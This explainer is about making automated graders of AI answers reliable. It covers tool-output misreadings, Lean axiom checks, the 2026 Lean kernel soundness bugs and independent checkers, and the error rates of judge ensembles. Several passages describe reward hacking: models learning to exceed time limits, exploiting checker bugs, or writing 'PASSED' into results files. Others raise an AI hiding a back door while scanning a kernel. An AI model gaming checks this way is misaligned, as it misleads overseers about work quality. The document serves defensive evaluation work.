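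Long output causes a different problem, because the context manager may shorten it before the model reads it. Suppose pytest prints a line of 60 characters for each of 200 tests, and the context manager keeps only the first 4,000 characters. The remaining text shows 66 passes and omits the failure of test 150. Keeping the end of the output would preserve pytest's summary but could remove a compiler's first error, which often causes the later ones. The software should therefore extract the exit code and test counts before it shortens anything, and tell the model that the text is incomplete.

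With computer algebra, the tool's own "don't know" can get lost in the code that reads it. When SymPy's `equals()` returns `None`, Python treats it as false in a condition, so this code rejects the candidate answer:

```python
if not candidate.equals(reference):
    verdict = "fail"
```

Replacing the condition with `candidate.equals(reference) is False` fixes the error. Mathematica's `TrueQ` function can cause the same error because it turns an unresolved comparison into `False`. Mathematica's `If` function avoids this by accepting a separate result for a condition that is neither true nor false.

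Lean output more often leads to false acceptances. Lean users write `sorry` in place of a proof they have not finished, and Lean then compiles the file with a warning instead of an error. A grader that looks only for errors would accept a theorem that nobody has proved. An added axiom does not even produce a warning:

```lean
axiom convenient : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := convenient
```

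The command `#print axioms wrong` lists the axioms that the theorem depends on, here `convenient`. If a proof depends on `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`. Mathlib's theorems need at most three standard axioms, so the grader should question anything else on the list. Searching the file for the word "sorry" is a weaker test, because the gap may be in an imported file.

### A third verdict

Most of these misreadings happen because the grader forces an incomplete result into "pass" or "fail". The fix is a third verdict, "undecided", which means that the check did not settle the question, whatever the reason.

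The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares programs for checking Lean proofs, already counts right, wrong and declined answers separately. Its page *Checker "kiota"* lists 242 right answers, no wrong ones and five declined tests. One of those five is a valid proof called "navier-stokes-euler", which kiota declined after about seven minutes. A grader with only two verdicts would have rejected it. The arena makes this error with another checker, nanoda. According to the page *Checker "nanoda"*, the software that connects nanoda to the arena cannot distinguish a rejected proof from other failures, so it reports all of them as rejections.

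When a candidate answer must pass several checks, it fails if any check fails, passes if every check passes, and is otherwise undecided. For example, a program with 199 passed tests and one skipped test is undecided. If one of the 199 had failed, the program would fail whatever the result of the skipped test.

When a check is undecided, the grader should try something else, such as a longer time limit, a different tool or a human reader. After a crash, the grader can run a known correct answer in the same environment. If that crashes too, the environment is probably at fault. If it runs normally, the candidate answer is the more likely cause, and a program that crashes on valid input has failed.

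The developer should also record how often each system's answers are undecided. If a training run discarded these answers, a model could learn to write programs that exceed the time limit whenever they would otherwise fail.

| Raw output | Verdict | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Every required test passed | Pass on those tests | Judge the inputs that the tests leave out |
| A valid test failed | Fail | Save the input so that others can repeat the test |
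| A required test is missing, SKIPPED or XFAIL | Undecided | Find out why, and run it if possible |
| Timeout or crash | Undecided, unless the specification makes it a failure | Run a known correct answer in the same environment |
| Output ends before the summary | Undecided | Read the complete saved output |
| `None` or an unevaluated comparison | Undecided | Try an exact method, or evaluate both formulas at a point |
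| Lean reports an error | Undecided on the claim, but fail if the task was to supply a Lean proof | Read the error, or look for a proof of the negation |
| Lean compiles, but the axiom list contains `sorryAx` or an axiom that the task does not permit | The same as for an error | Find the gap |
| Lean compiles and the axiom list contains only permitted axioms | Pass on the formal statement | Compare the statement with the original claim |

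### Lean's kernel and what surrounds it

A third verdict does not help if the tool gives a clear but wrong answer. Lean's main safeguard against this is its kernel. When someone writes `by norm_num`, a program called a tactic looks for a proof and builds a proof term, which is a detailed record of the argument. The kernel then checks the term against the statement.

Nobody has to trust the tactic, because a bad term should fail the kernel's check. For example, the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) mention a bug that made the `grind` tactic treat some equal values as different. In one case, the tactic produced a proof that the kernel rejected.

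A soundness bug is a fault that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and one such bug can be enough to prove anything.

Besides the kernel, the trusted part includes the compiler that built the kernel, the library that handles very large numbers, the operating system, the computer itself and the software that displays the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny false proof of the theorem with blue checkmarks beside it. The error was in one of Lean's functions for cutting up strings, not in the kernel, and it affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The false proof can be detected by checking its list of axioms.

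Another risk comes from metaprograms, pieces of Lean code that run while Lean compiles a file. The Lean Language Reference warns that they can perform any action, so building a malicious library without protection could compromise the whole system and make later checks meaningless. It recommends using Comparator, the program that compares a solution file with a separate challenge file. Comparator compiles the solution inside a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach, and exports the proof so that the kernel can check it in a separate process. According to Reservoir, the user must still trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware.

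### The soundness bugs of July and August 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had written in Lean with help from AI. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it relied on a bug in the kernel.

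According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan then reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The Lean developers pushed a fix an hour later and released Lean 4.32.2 (2026) the same day, three days after the false proof became public.

It was the second soundness bug of the month. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 (2026) fixed it on 22 July. After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. The developers had fixed them all by 1 August, and the regular release of 10 August included the fixes. The table lists the faults that the release notes describe as actual or possible soundness bugs.

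| First release with the fix | Fault | Affected Comparator? | Did nanoda share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Missing check on one kind of definition | No | Not reported |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Missing check on some nested data types | Yes | No, but older versions had a separate bug |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Some types wrongly classified | Yes | No |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Clash between internal names | No | No |
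| 4.33.0, 10 August | Fault in the module system | No | No |
| 4.33.0, 10 August | Missing check on variables (possible soundness bug) | No | No |

The faults that did not affect Comparator are less serious than they may seem. The 22 July fault, for instance, can be exploited only if a malicious metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has simpler ways to fake a result. The two faults that did affect Comparator remain after export to a separate process, so a user who followed the recommended procedure with only the official kernel could have accepted a false theorem.

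An honest author is unlikely to accidentally trigger the Collatz bug or the ones Selsam found, because, as de Moura explains, they can be reached only through metaprogramming. In the Collatz case, Lean's ordinary front end checks the part of the definition that the kernel missed.

The search continued after the August release. The arena page *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records another bug, in which the kernel's stored results from earlier comparisons could make a wrong comparison succeed. The official kernel, nanoda and several other checkers now reject the test, while one checker declines it and another crashes.

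### What a second checker adds

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, while the official kernel is written in C++. If each checker wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. That calculation is reasonable for accidental errors, but it does not apply to someone searching for a false proof, who needs only one file that both checkers accept.

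Kumar's file was such a case. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted it, although nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug. Nanoda checked the part of the proof that the official kernel skipped, but it had a separate bug, and the file was built to include an error there that the old version could not detect. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before the report to Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

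Some checkers are less independent than nanoda. For example, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the kernel's code. A grader gains little from a second checker if both contain the same mistake, even if they are written in different languages.

Lawrence Paulson, who works on a different proof assistant, Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case in which one caught a soundness error that had passed through a proof assistant's kernel. Separate checking also requires the system to store large proof terms, which he compares to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it won't start when the first one breaks down.

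De Moura partly answered this in a postmortem two days later. Nanoda caught every bug that Selsam found, so it would have stopped false proofs that used only those bugs. But Selsam found them by searching the kernel, and the postmortem gives no example of nanoda exposing an already published false proof. Paulson's observation about the past may therefore still hold, but it seems a weak reason to skip the second check now that AI can find kernel bugs quickly. Running nanoda adds little work for a grader on most proofs, since Lean already produces the proof terms.

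A different approach is to prove that a kernel has no such bugs. De Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (15 October 2026) that Lean 4.35.0 includes four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. It therefore cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

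Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche give a wrong answer. To guard against them, the developers translated it into Rust as con-ron and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Sharing the algorithm is acceptable because the proof already covers it, and the two programs use different compilers and runtimes. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all the kernels on a proof.

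### Hales's assessment of Lean

Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres and led the project to formalise that proof, considers how far mathematicians can rely on Lean. He values mathematics above all for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability". He discusses the theory behind Lean first, then the program.

Lean uses type theory, which treats constructions such as Russell's set of all sets that do not contain themselves as errors of syntax. Most mathematicians are more used to set theory. Hales reassures them by citing Benjamin Werner, who in 1997 translated set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms. These axioms posit inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms cannot prove they exist.

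Bresolin and Mamino (2026) have since tightened the connection in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. They show that Lean's type theory and set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers (second-order arithmetic). So if Lean's theory proved a false statement of this kind, that set theory would too.

This is a strong argument for the theory, and the summer's bugs don't weaken it, because they were all programming mistakes. But it doesn't protect against such mistakes, and Hales is much more worried about the program. Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese article about the post, reports that Hales accepts the potential of AI-generated formal proofs but asks whether mathematicians can still judge the whole chain of verification. AI has already scanned the kernel for bugs, and Hales asks how anyone could prove that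 it left no hidden flaw or back door while scanning or repairing it.

The events of the summer support part of this concern. Even a scanner that never edits the code could report some bugs and conceal others. But the AI-assisted searches exposed real faults that people had missed, and leaving those in place would hardly have been safer. If several organisations searched with different models, concealment would be harder, since every model would have to miss or hide the same bug.

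Con-leche, released six days after Hales's post, is a partial answer, although Anthropic's model Claude wrote both the kernel and its proof, under close human supervision. If Claude had hidden a soundness flaw in the code, the theorem that con-leche is consistent would be false. A proof of it could then pass only by exploiting a flaw in the kernel that checked it, relying on a bad axiom, or proving a weaker statement than its readers think. The official kernel checked this proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. Other kernels can check it too, and kiota accepts a test called "con-leche", presumably the same development. A person still has to read the theorem's statement to make sure it isn't weaker than it seems.

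A more immediate risk for a grader is that the system submitting an answer has learned to get past the checker. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, argues that rewarding agents for satisfying a formal checker will train them towards the checker's bugs. This concern is realistic, since Kumar's file shows that a model can help build a proof that passes two checkers. It applies much less to a mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true.

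Published results do not yet show how much Lean reduces errors in practice. Xena notes that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, and that the three papers retracted because of a sign error had none. But even if retractions were unrelated to Lean code, all three would be papers without code about 17% of the time. The three may also share one mistake, which would weaken the evidence further.

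### Keeping verdicts reliable

A developer should record the exact version of every tool and use the same versions throughout a batch of verdicts. In an example from the site Artificial Wasteland, Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms for a one-line proof about even numbers, while Lean 4.36.0 lists a third, `Classical.choice`, for the same file. The newer version reaches a fact from Lean's library by a different route, but the theorem's meaning is unchanged. A grader that permitted only the first two axioms would pass the proof under 4.35.0 and fail it under 4.36.0. Two of the site's 26 files also stopped compiling under the newer version.

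Keeping old versions indefinitely is dangerous, as the week-old copy of nanoda shows. The developer should install security fixes promptly and recheck the verdicts they affect. For the Collatz bug, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected. Only the passes need rechecking here, because a soundness bug can cause false acceptances but not false rejections. If the grader supplied rewards for training, rechecking can show which rewards were wrong, but it cannot undo what the model learned from them.

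This takes little time for most proofs, but de Moura writes that the current method of checking with external kernels does not scale to the largest ones. One project has over 50 million lines, about four times as many as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A grader that cannot finish the second check on such a proof should report that only the official kernel accepted it.

The candidate answer must not be able to change the record of its own result. If a submitted program can write to the test results file that the grader reads, it can add "PASSED". The tests should therefore run in a sandbox, and a process outside it should write the verdict. For Lean, the order of steps matters too. Comparator's instructions, copied on Ecosyste.ms, assume that the user has never compiled the solution file before, because compiling it could alter the challenge file and make Comparator look for a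 proof of a different statement. They also assume that the user runs Comparator from an account without special privileges.

Finally, the developer should keep the complete raw output of each run, along with the query, the exit code, the time limit and the tool versions. Yin and colleagues could trace the skipped-test error through 190 test cases because they had kept the pytest output. If they had saved only the verdicts, the skipped tests would have looked the same as the passes.

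## Calculating the error rate of the whole grader

A grader with an almost perfect tool can still give many wrong verdicts, because the neural network can make mistakes when it chooses the checks, writes the queries and reads the replies. The error rate of the whole grader is at most the sum of the error rates of the separate steps, by a standard rule of probability called the union bound.

### Adding up the four steps

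Let R, Q, T and I stand for errors in routing, query writing, the tool and interpretation. We define them so that a grader that makes none of these errors gives the right verdict. For example, if the grader leaves part of an answer to the network's own judgement and that judgement is wrong, this counts as a routing error. A wrong verdict then requires at least one of the four errors, so

P(wrong verdict) ≤ P(R or Q or T or I) ≤ P(R) + P(Q) + P(T) + P(I)

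The last step holds because the sum counts a verdict with two errors twice.

Suppose, for illustration, that the error rates are 5% for routing, 8% for queries, 0.01% for the tool and 1% for interpretation. The chance of a wrong verdict is then at most 14.01%. A perfect tool would lower this limit only to 14.00%, while halving the query errors would lower it to 10.01%. The tool's rate assumes that nobody is exploiting a kernel bug.

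Each rate covers a whole verdict, however many calls it needs. If a proof needs 40 queries and each is wrong with probability 0.2%, the query rate is at most 40 × 0.2% = 8%. This bound holds even if the calls aren't independent, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes about a similar sum.

### When errors overlap, cancel or compound

If the four errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

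1 − 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.9999 × 0.99 ≈ 13.48%

This is close to the bound because two errors rarely occur together when the rates are small. With ten steps that each fail 8% of the time, the sum is 80% but the product formula gives 57%.

The product formula is exact, even if the errors are not independent, when each rate counts only cases in which all earlier steps went right. A developer can get such a rate by measuring interpretation errors only on the output of correct queries. If the rates are measured over all cases and the developer doesn't know how the errors overlap, the chance of at least one error could be anywhere from 8%, if the other errors occur only alongside query errors, to 14.01%.

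The chance of a wrong verdict can be lower still, because some errors don't change the verdict. If a grader skips a stanza when it copies the 321-word eucalyptus poem into Python, the count is wrong but still below 350, so the verdict is right. Two errors can also cancel out, as when a script prints True for a wrong answer and the network misreads this as a rejection.

Errors compound when one makes another more likely. Suppose the network misreads 0.5% of outputs from good queries but 6.75% of outputs from bad ones, perhaps because bad scripts print unlabelled numbers. With 8% bad queries, the average misreading rate is the same 1% as before. Fixing the queries would also halve the interpretation errors.

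### False acceptance, false rejection and base rates

A single error rate can make a grader that rejects everything look good, so developers need separate rates for correct and wrong candidates. The union bound applies to each group, but each step's error rate will differ between the groups. For example, a formal statement that is too weak causes false acceptances, while an unnecessary condition in a checker causes false rejections.

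Which error does more harm depends on how the developer uses the grader. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines a coding agent whose patches a language model accepts or rejects. With one attempt per task, this filter lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. With four or more attempts, a strict filter was worth using.

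The share of accepted answers that are correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all candidate answers that are correct. In the main VerifierBench comparison by Yin and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and failed to reject 5.4% of invalid ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 candidates and counts every failure to reject as an acceptance.

| Correct candidates | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
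|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 3,370 | 270 | 93% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,348 | 432 | 76% |
| 100 (1%) | 67 | 535 | 11% |

The calculation is only illustrative, because the two rates are averages over tasks. Many of the checkers rejected everything, so few individual tasks have rates near the average. A real batch of answers would also have a different mix of tasks.

At a base rate of 1%, accepting every correct answer would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct only from 11% to 16%. To reach 90% while still accepting 67.4% of correct answers, the grader would have to accept fewer than 0.08% of wrong ones.

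Research mathematics can have base rates this low. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports a project that used AI to screen 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. Human experts evaluated the results and classed 13 conjectures as addressed, of which five seemed to have new solutions and eight had solutions already in the literature. Suppose the AI had proposed one answer to each conjecture, and only those 13 were correct. A grader with the rates above would accept about 9 correct answers and 37 wrong ones. It would still be useful, since the experts would read 46 answers instead of 700, but they would miss about four correct ones.

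A developer can also work backwards from the share of answers that the grader passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the estimate

true share correct = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share passed, q₁ is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a grader with q₁ = 0.674 and q₀ = 0.946 passes 17.8% of answers, the formula gives 0.124/0.62, or 20%.

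At low base rates, the estimate is very sensitive to q₀. If the grader passes 6.02% of answers, the formula estimates that 1% are correct. But if q₀ is really 0.940 instead of 0.946, the same pass rate implies that only 0.03% are correct.

### Running the grader several times

Suppose each run of a grader is wrong 20% of the time, and the developer takes a majority vote over five runs. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when three, four or five runs are wrong, which has probability

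10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

If every run misinterprets the task in the same way, a majority vote is wrong exactly as often as a single run.

Most graders are probably somewhere in between. Suppose all five runs are wrong on the same 10% of candidates, and each run is independently wrong on one in nine of the others. A single run is again wrong 20% of the time, but the majority vote is wrong 11% of the time. More runs would bring this closer to 10% but never below it.

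#### The stochastic oracle in debate theory

Repetition works much better in the theory of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a verifier with limited resources. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses a protocol with a stochastic oracle, which answers each query with a random bit. Its answers are independent, even when a query is repeated.

In this protocol, one debater states the probability that each step of a computation will produce a 1. If the other debater objects, the verifier draws 192d² log 100 fresh samples of that step and rejects the stated probability if it differs from their average by at least 1/(4d). The number d depends on how sensitive the computation is to small changes in the oracle's answers. It is at least 150 in the paper's theorems, so the verifier needs at least about 20 million samples (using the natural logarithm).

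The oracle stands for human judgement or other outside feedback, such as search results and sensor readings. The verifier estimates the oracle's own probability of answering 1, so each additional sample tends to improve the estimate.

Rerunning a script in a deterministic tool such as Python adds no information about the candidate answer. If the script tests the wrong property, every rerun will test that same wrong property.

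A language model with random sampling is closer to the stochastic oracle, because its replies to a fixed prompt can be independent draws. But these draws show which verdict the model tends to give, and that verdict may be wrong. If the model misjudges a particular proof 90% of the time, a majority of five runs will be wrong 99% of the time. Real graders therefore break the assumption that errors are independent across a batch of candidates, since some candidates are misjudged in nearly every run and others in almost none. Runs that reuse one script or read each other's verdicts are not independent even on a single candidate.

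#### Evidence on repeated judgements

Taking the majority verdict of repeated runs makes verdicts more stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single run of a language model judge matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and the majority of about 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which can be wrong.

Iyengar used verdicts from eight language model judges on answers to the mathematics problems in MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Replacing a single call with the majority verdict of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. False acceptances grew by a factor of 1.052 and true acceptances by 1.026. On a single task with fixed rates, this would lower the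 share of accepted answers that are correct, but averaged over the actual tasks, that share hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, majority voting over nine calls reduced the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones.

A stricter rule passes an answer only if every run accepts it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this rule by giving each wrong answer its own false-acceptance rate. For example, suppose 90% of wrong answers have a rate of 10% and the other 10% always pass. A single run then accepts 19% of wrong answers. If errors were independent at that rate, three runs would all accept 0.7% of wrong answers, but here they all accept 10.1%, nearly all of which always pass. The rule also rejects more correct answers than a single run does. If each run independently accepts 90% of correct answers,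 all three accept 73%.

Asking a language model to judge specific possible errors can catch more invalid solutions than repeatedly asking it to judge the whole solution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares these two methods on solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. In the first, the model judged each whole solution 16 times. In the second, it proposed specific errors and judged each one 16 times. The researchers set the thresholds on 100 valid solutions, aiming to reject at most 5% of valid ones. At least two of those 100 had received 16 rejecting votes out of 16, so the first method's threshold rose above 16 and it could not reject any solution. In the test, it therefore caught none of the 58 invalid solutions, while the second method caught 45 and rejected two of 50 valid solutions.

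### Panels of different models

A developer might hope to get independent errors by using different models. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the effective number of independent judges as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent, and even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The sample included many items on which human readers disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

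Stronger models' errors are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the formula gave them an effective number of only 1.4 judges. Adding other models, including five much weaker ones, raised the effective number to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. The formula measures how much independent information a panel has, so it is a poor guide to which panel is most accurate.

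The grader should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the candidate answer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the others' errors, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

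### Choosing the best of many candidates

Generating more candidates does not always raise the share of false acceptances among the winners. Suppose a system generates N candidates for one task and submits a random one of those that the grader accepts. Let a be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. Iyengar proves that the submitted answer is correct with probability

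(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the chance that the grader accepts at least one candidate.

The share of false acceptances rises when the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 50% of candidates correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. With the acceptance rates from the base-rate table, 100 tasks give these results:

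| Candidates per task | Correct answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted | No answer accepted | Wrong share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 4 | 79 | 19% |
| 20 | 50 | 35 | 14 | 41% |

With one candidate, the grader rarely accepts anything on the hard tasks. With 20, it accepts an answer on 71% of the hard tasks, and 89% of those answers are wrong. The system solves far more tasks, but users have less reason to trust an accepted answer.

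Human checks show the same pattern. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one. Experts examined a sample of the accepted answers and judged 28% wrong for problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that examined accepted answers found far fewer errors, at most 24.4% in any group.

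Choosing the highest score adds another problem, because it favours the answers the grader overrates most. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of being a wrong answer that exploits a flaw in the grader and gets the top score. The chance that the system submits such an answer rises to 9.6% with 10 candidates and 63% with 100. T1's veto would help only if the tool could detect the exploit.

High scores can also be good evidence of correctness. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the answer with the best combined score got 86% to 93% right on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for choosing by judges' votes. On GPQA, the combined score got only about 43% right, less than a single judge call. A developer therefore has to test the selection rule on the kind of task it will be used for.

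Running the grader enough times independently would control the risk from selection. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* shows that if every wrong candidate has at most a one-in-three chance of passing a single run, a majority vote over at least 18 log(M/δ) independent runs keeps the chance of any false selection in M decisions below δ. For a total risk of 1%, this requires 209 runs per decision for 1,000 decisions and only 333 for a million. But the one-in-three limit must hold for every wrong candidate, and the wrong MATH-500 answers that six or more of eight judges accepted violate it.

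### Measuring errors by step

A developer can find out which step needs work by running the grader on candidate answers with known labels and assigning each wrong verdict to a step. Human reviewers for the tool-use benchmark *MCP-Atlas* (2026) classified failures similarly, as errors in tool selection, tool input or interpretation. For a grader, the developer also needs a category for faults in the tool itself.

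Reading logs is often not enough to identify the step that caused a failure. According to *DoVer* (2025), the best language models then available identified the failing step from logs less than 10% of the time, partly because some runs had several separate errors. A more reliable method is to replace one step with a human-checked version, rerun everything after it, and see whether the verdict changes.

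*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used this method on an image-captioning system. One component listed the objects in the image, another wrote possible captions, and a third chose among them. Crowd workers corrected the output of one component at a time. Correcting the list of objects improved the system by 18%, correcting the captions by 3%, and correcting the final choice by 27%. The designers had expected the list of objects to matter most.

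For a grader, the results might look like this, with invented numbers for 1,000 labelled candidates:

| Step replaced | What a person supplies | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 120 |
| Routing | The parts to check and a tool for each | 85 |
| Query | A correct query for each check that the grader chose | 60 |
| Tool | The correct output for the same query | 120 |
| Interpretation | The verdict that the output supports | 112 |

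Here the developer should work on queries first. The four reductions add up to 103, so at least 17 verdicts stay wrong no matter which one step is replaced, and fixing them may require changing two steps together.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, calls the drop in the error rate after such a replacement "stage sensitivity" and warns that it does not prove the step was the only cause. For instance, a good interpretation step might compensate for a bad query. The developer should also rerun the grader with nothing replaced, because random sampling alone will change some verdicts.

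A correction can make the result worse. In one of the captioning examples, workers removed a wrongly detected computer from the list for a picture of a teddy bear in glasses. The next component then assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

*CausalFlow* (2026) automates the method for agents. A language model proposes several replacements for a step, and the system counts the step as a cause of the failure if any of them turns failure into success. This is risky for a grader with only two verdicts, because a bad replacement can flip a wrong verdict to the right one by accident. A person should check that each replacement is correct.

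The developer should report undecided answers separately for correct and wrong answers. If a grader passes 700 of 1,000 correct answers, fails 100 and leaves 200 undecided, its false-rejection rate is 10% over all correct answers, or 12.5% over those it decided. Counting the undecided answers as failures would raise the rate to 30%.

Establishing a very low error rate takes many examples. If a grader accepts none of n independent wrong answers, its actual false-acceptance rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.08%, roughly what the 1% example above requires, would take nearly 4,000 wrong answers with no false acceptances. Small variations on one wrong answer don't count as independent examples.

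These measurements apply only to the system that produced the candidates. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and fairly weak model, but 31% of wrong programs by GPT-4o. The stronger model's mistakes were harder to detect with the same tests. A developer should therefore measure the grader again whenever a new model starts producing the candidates.
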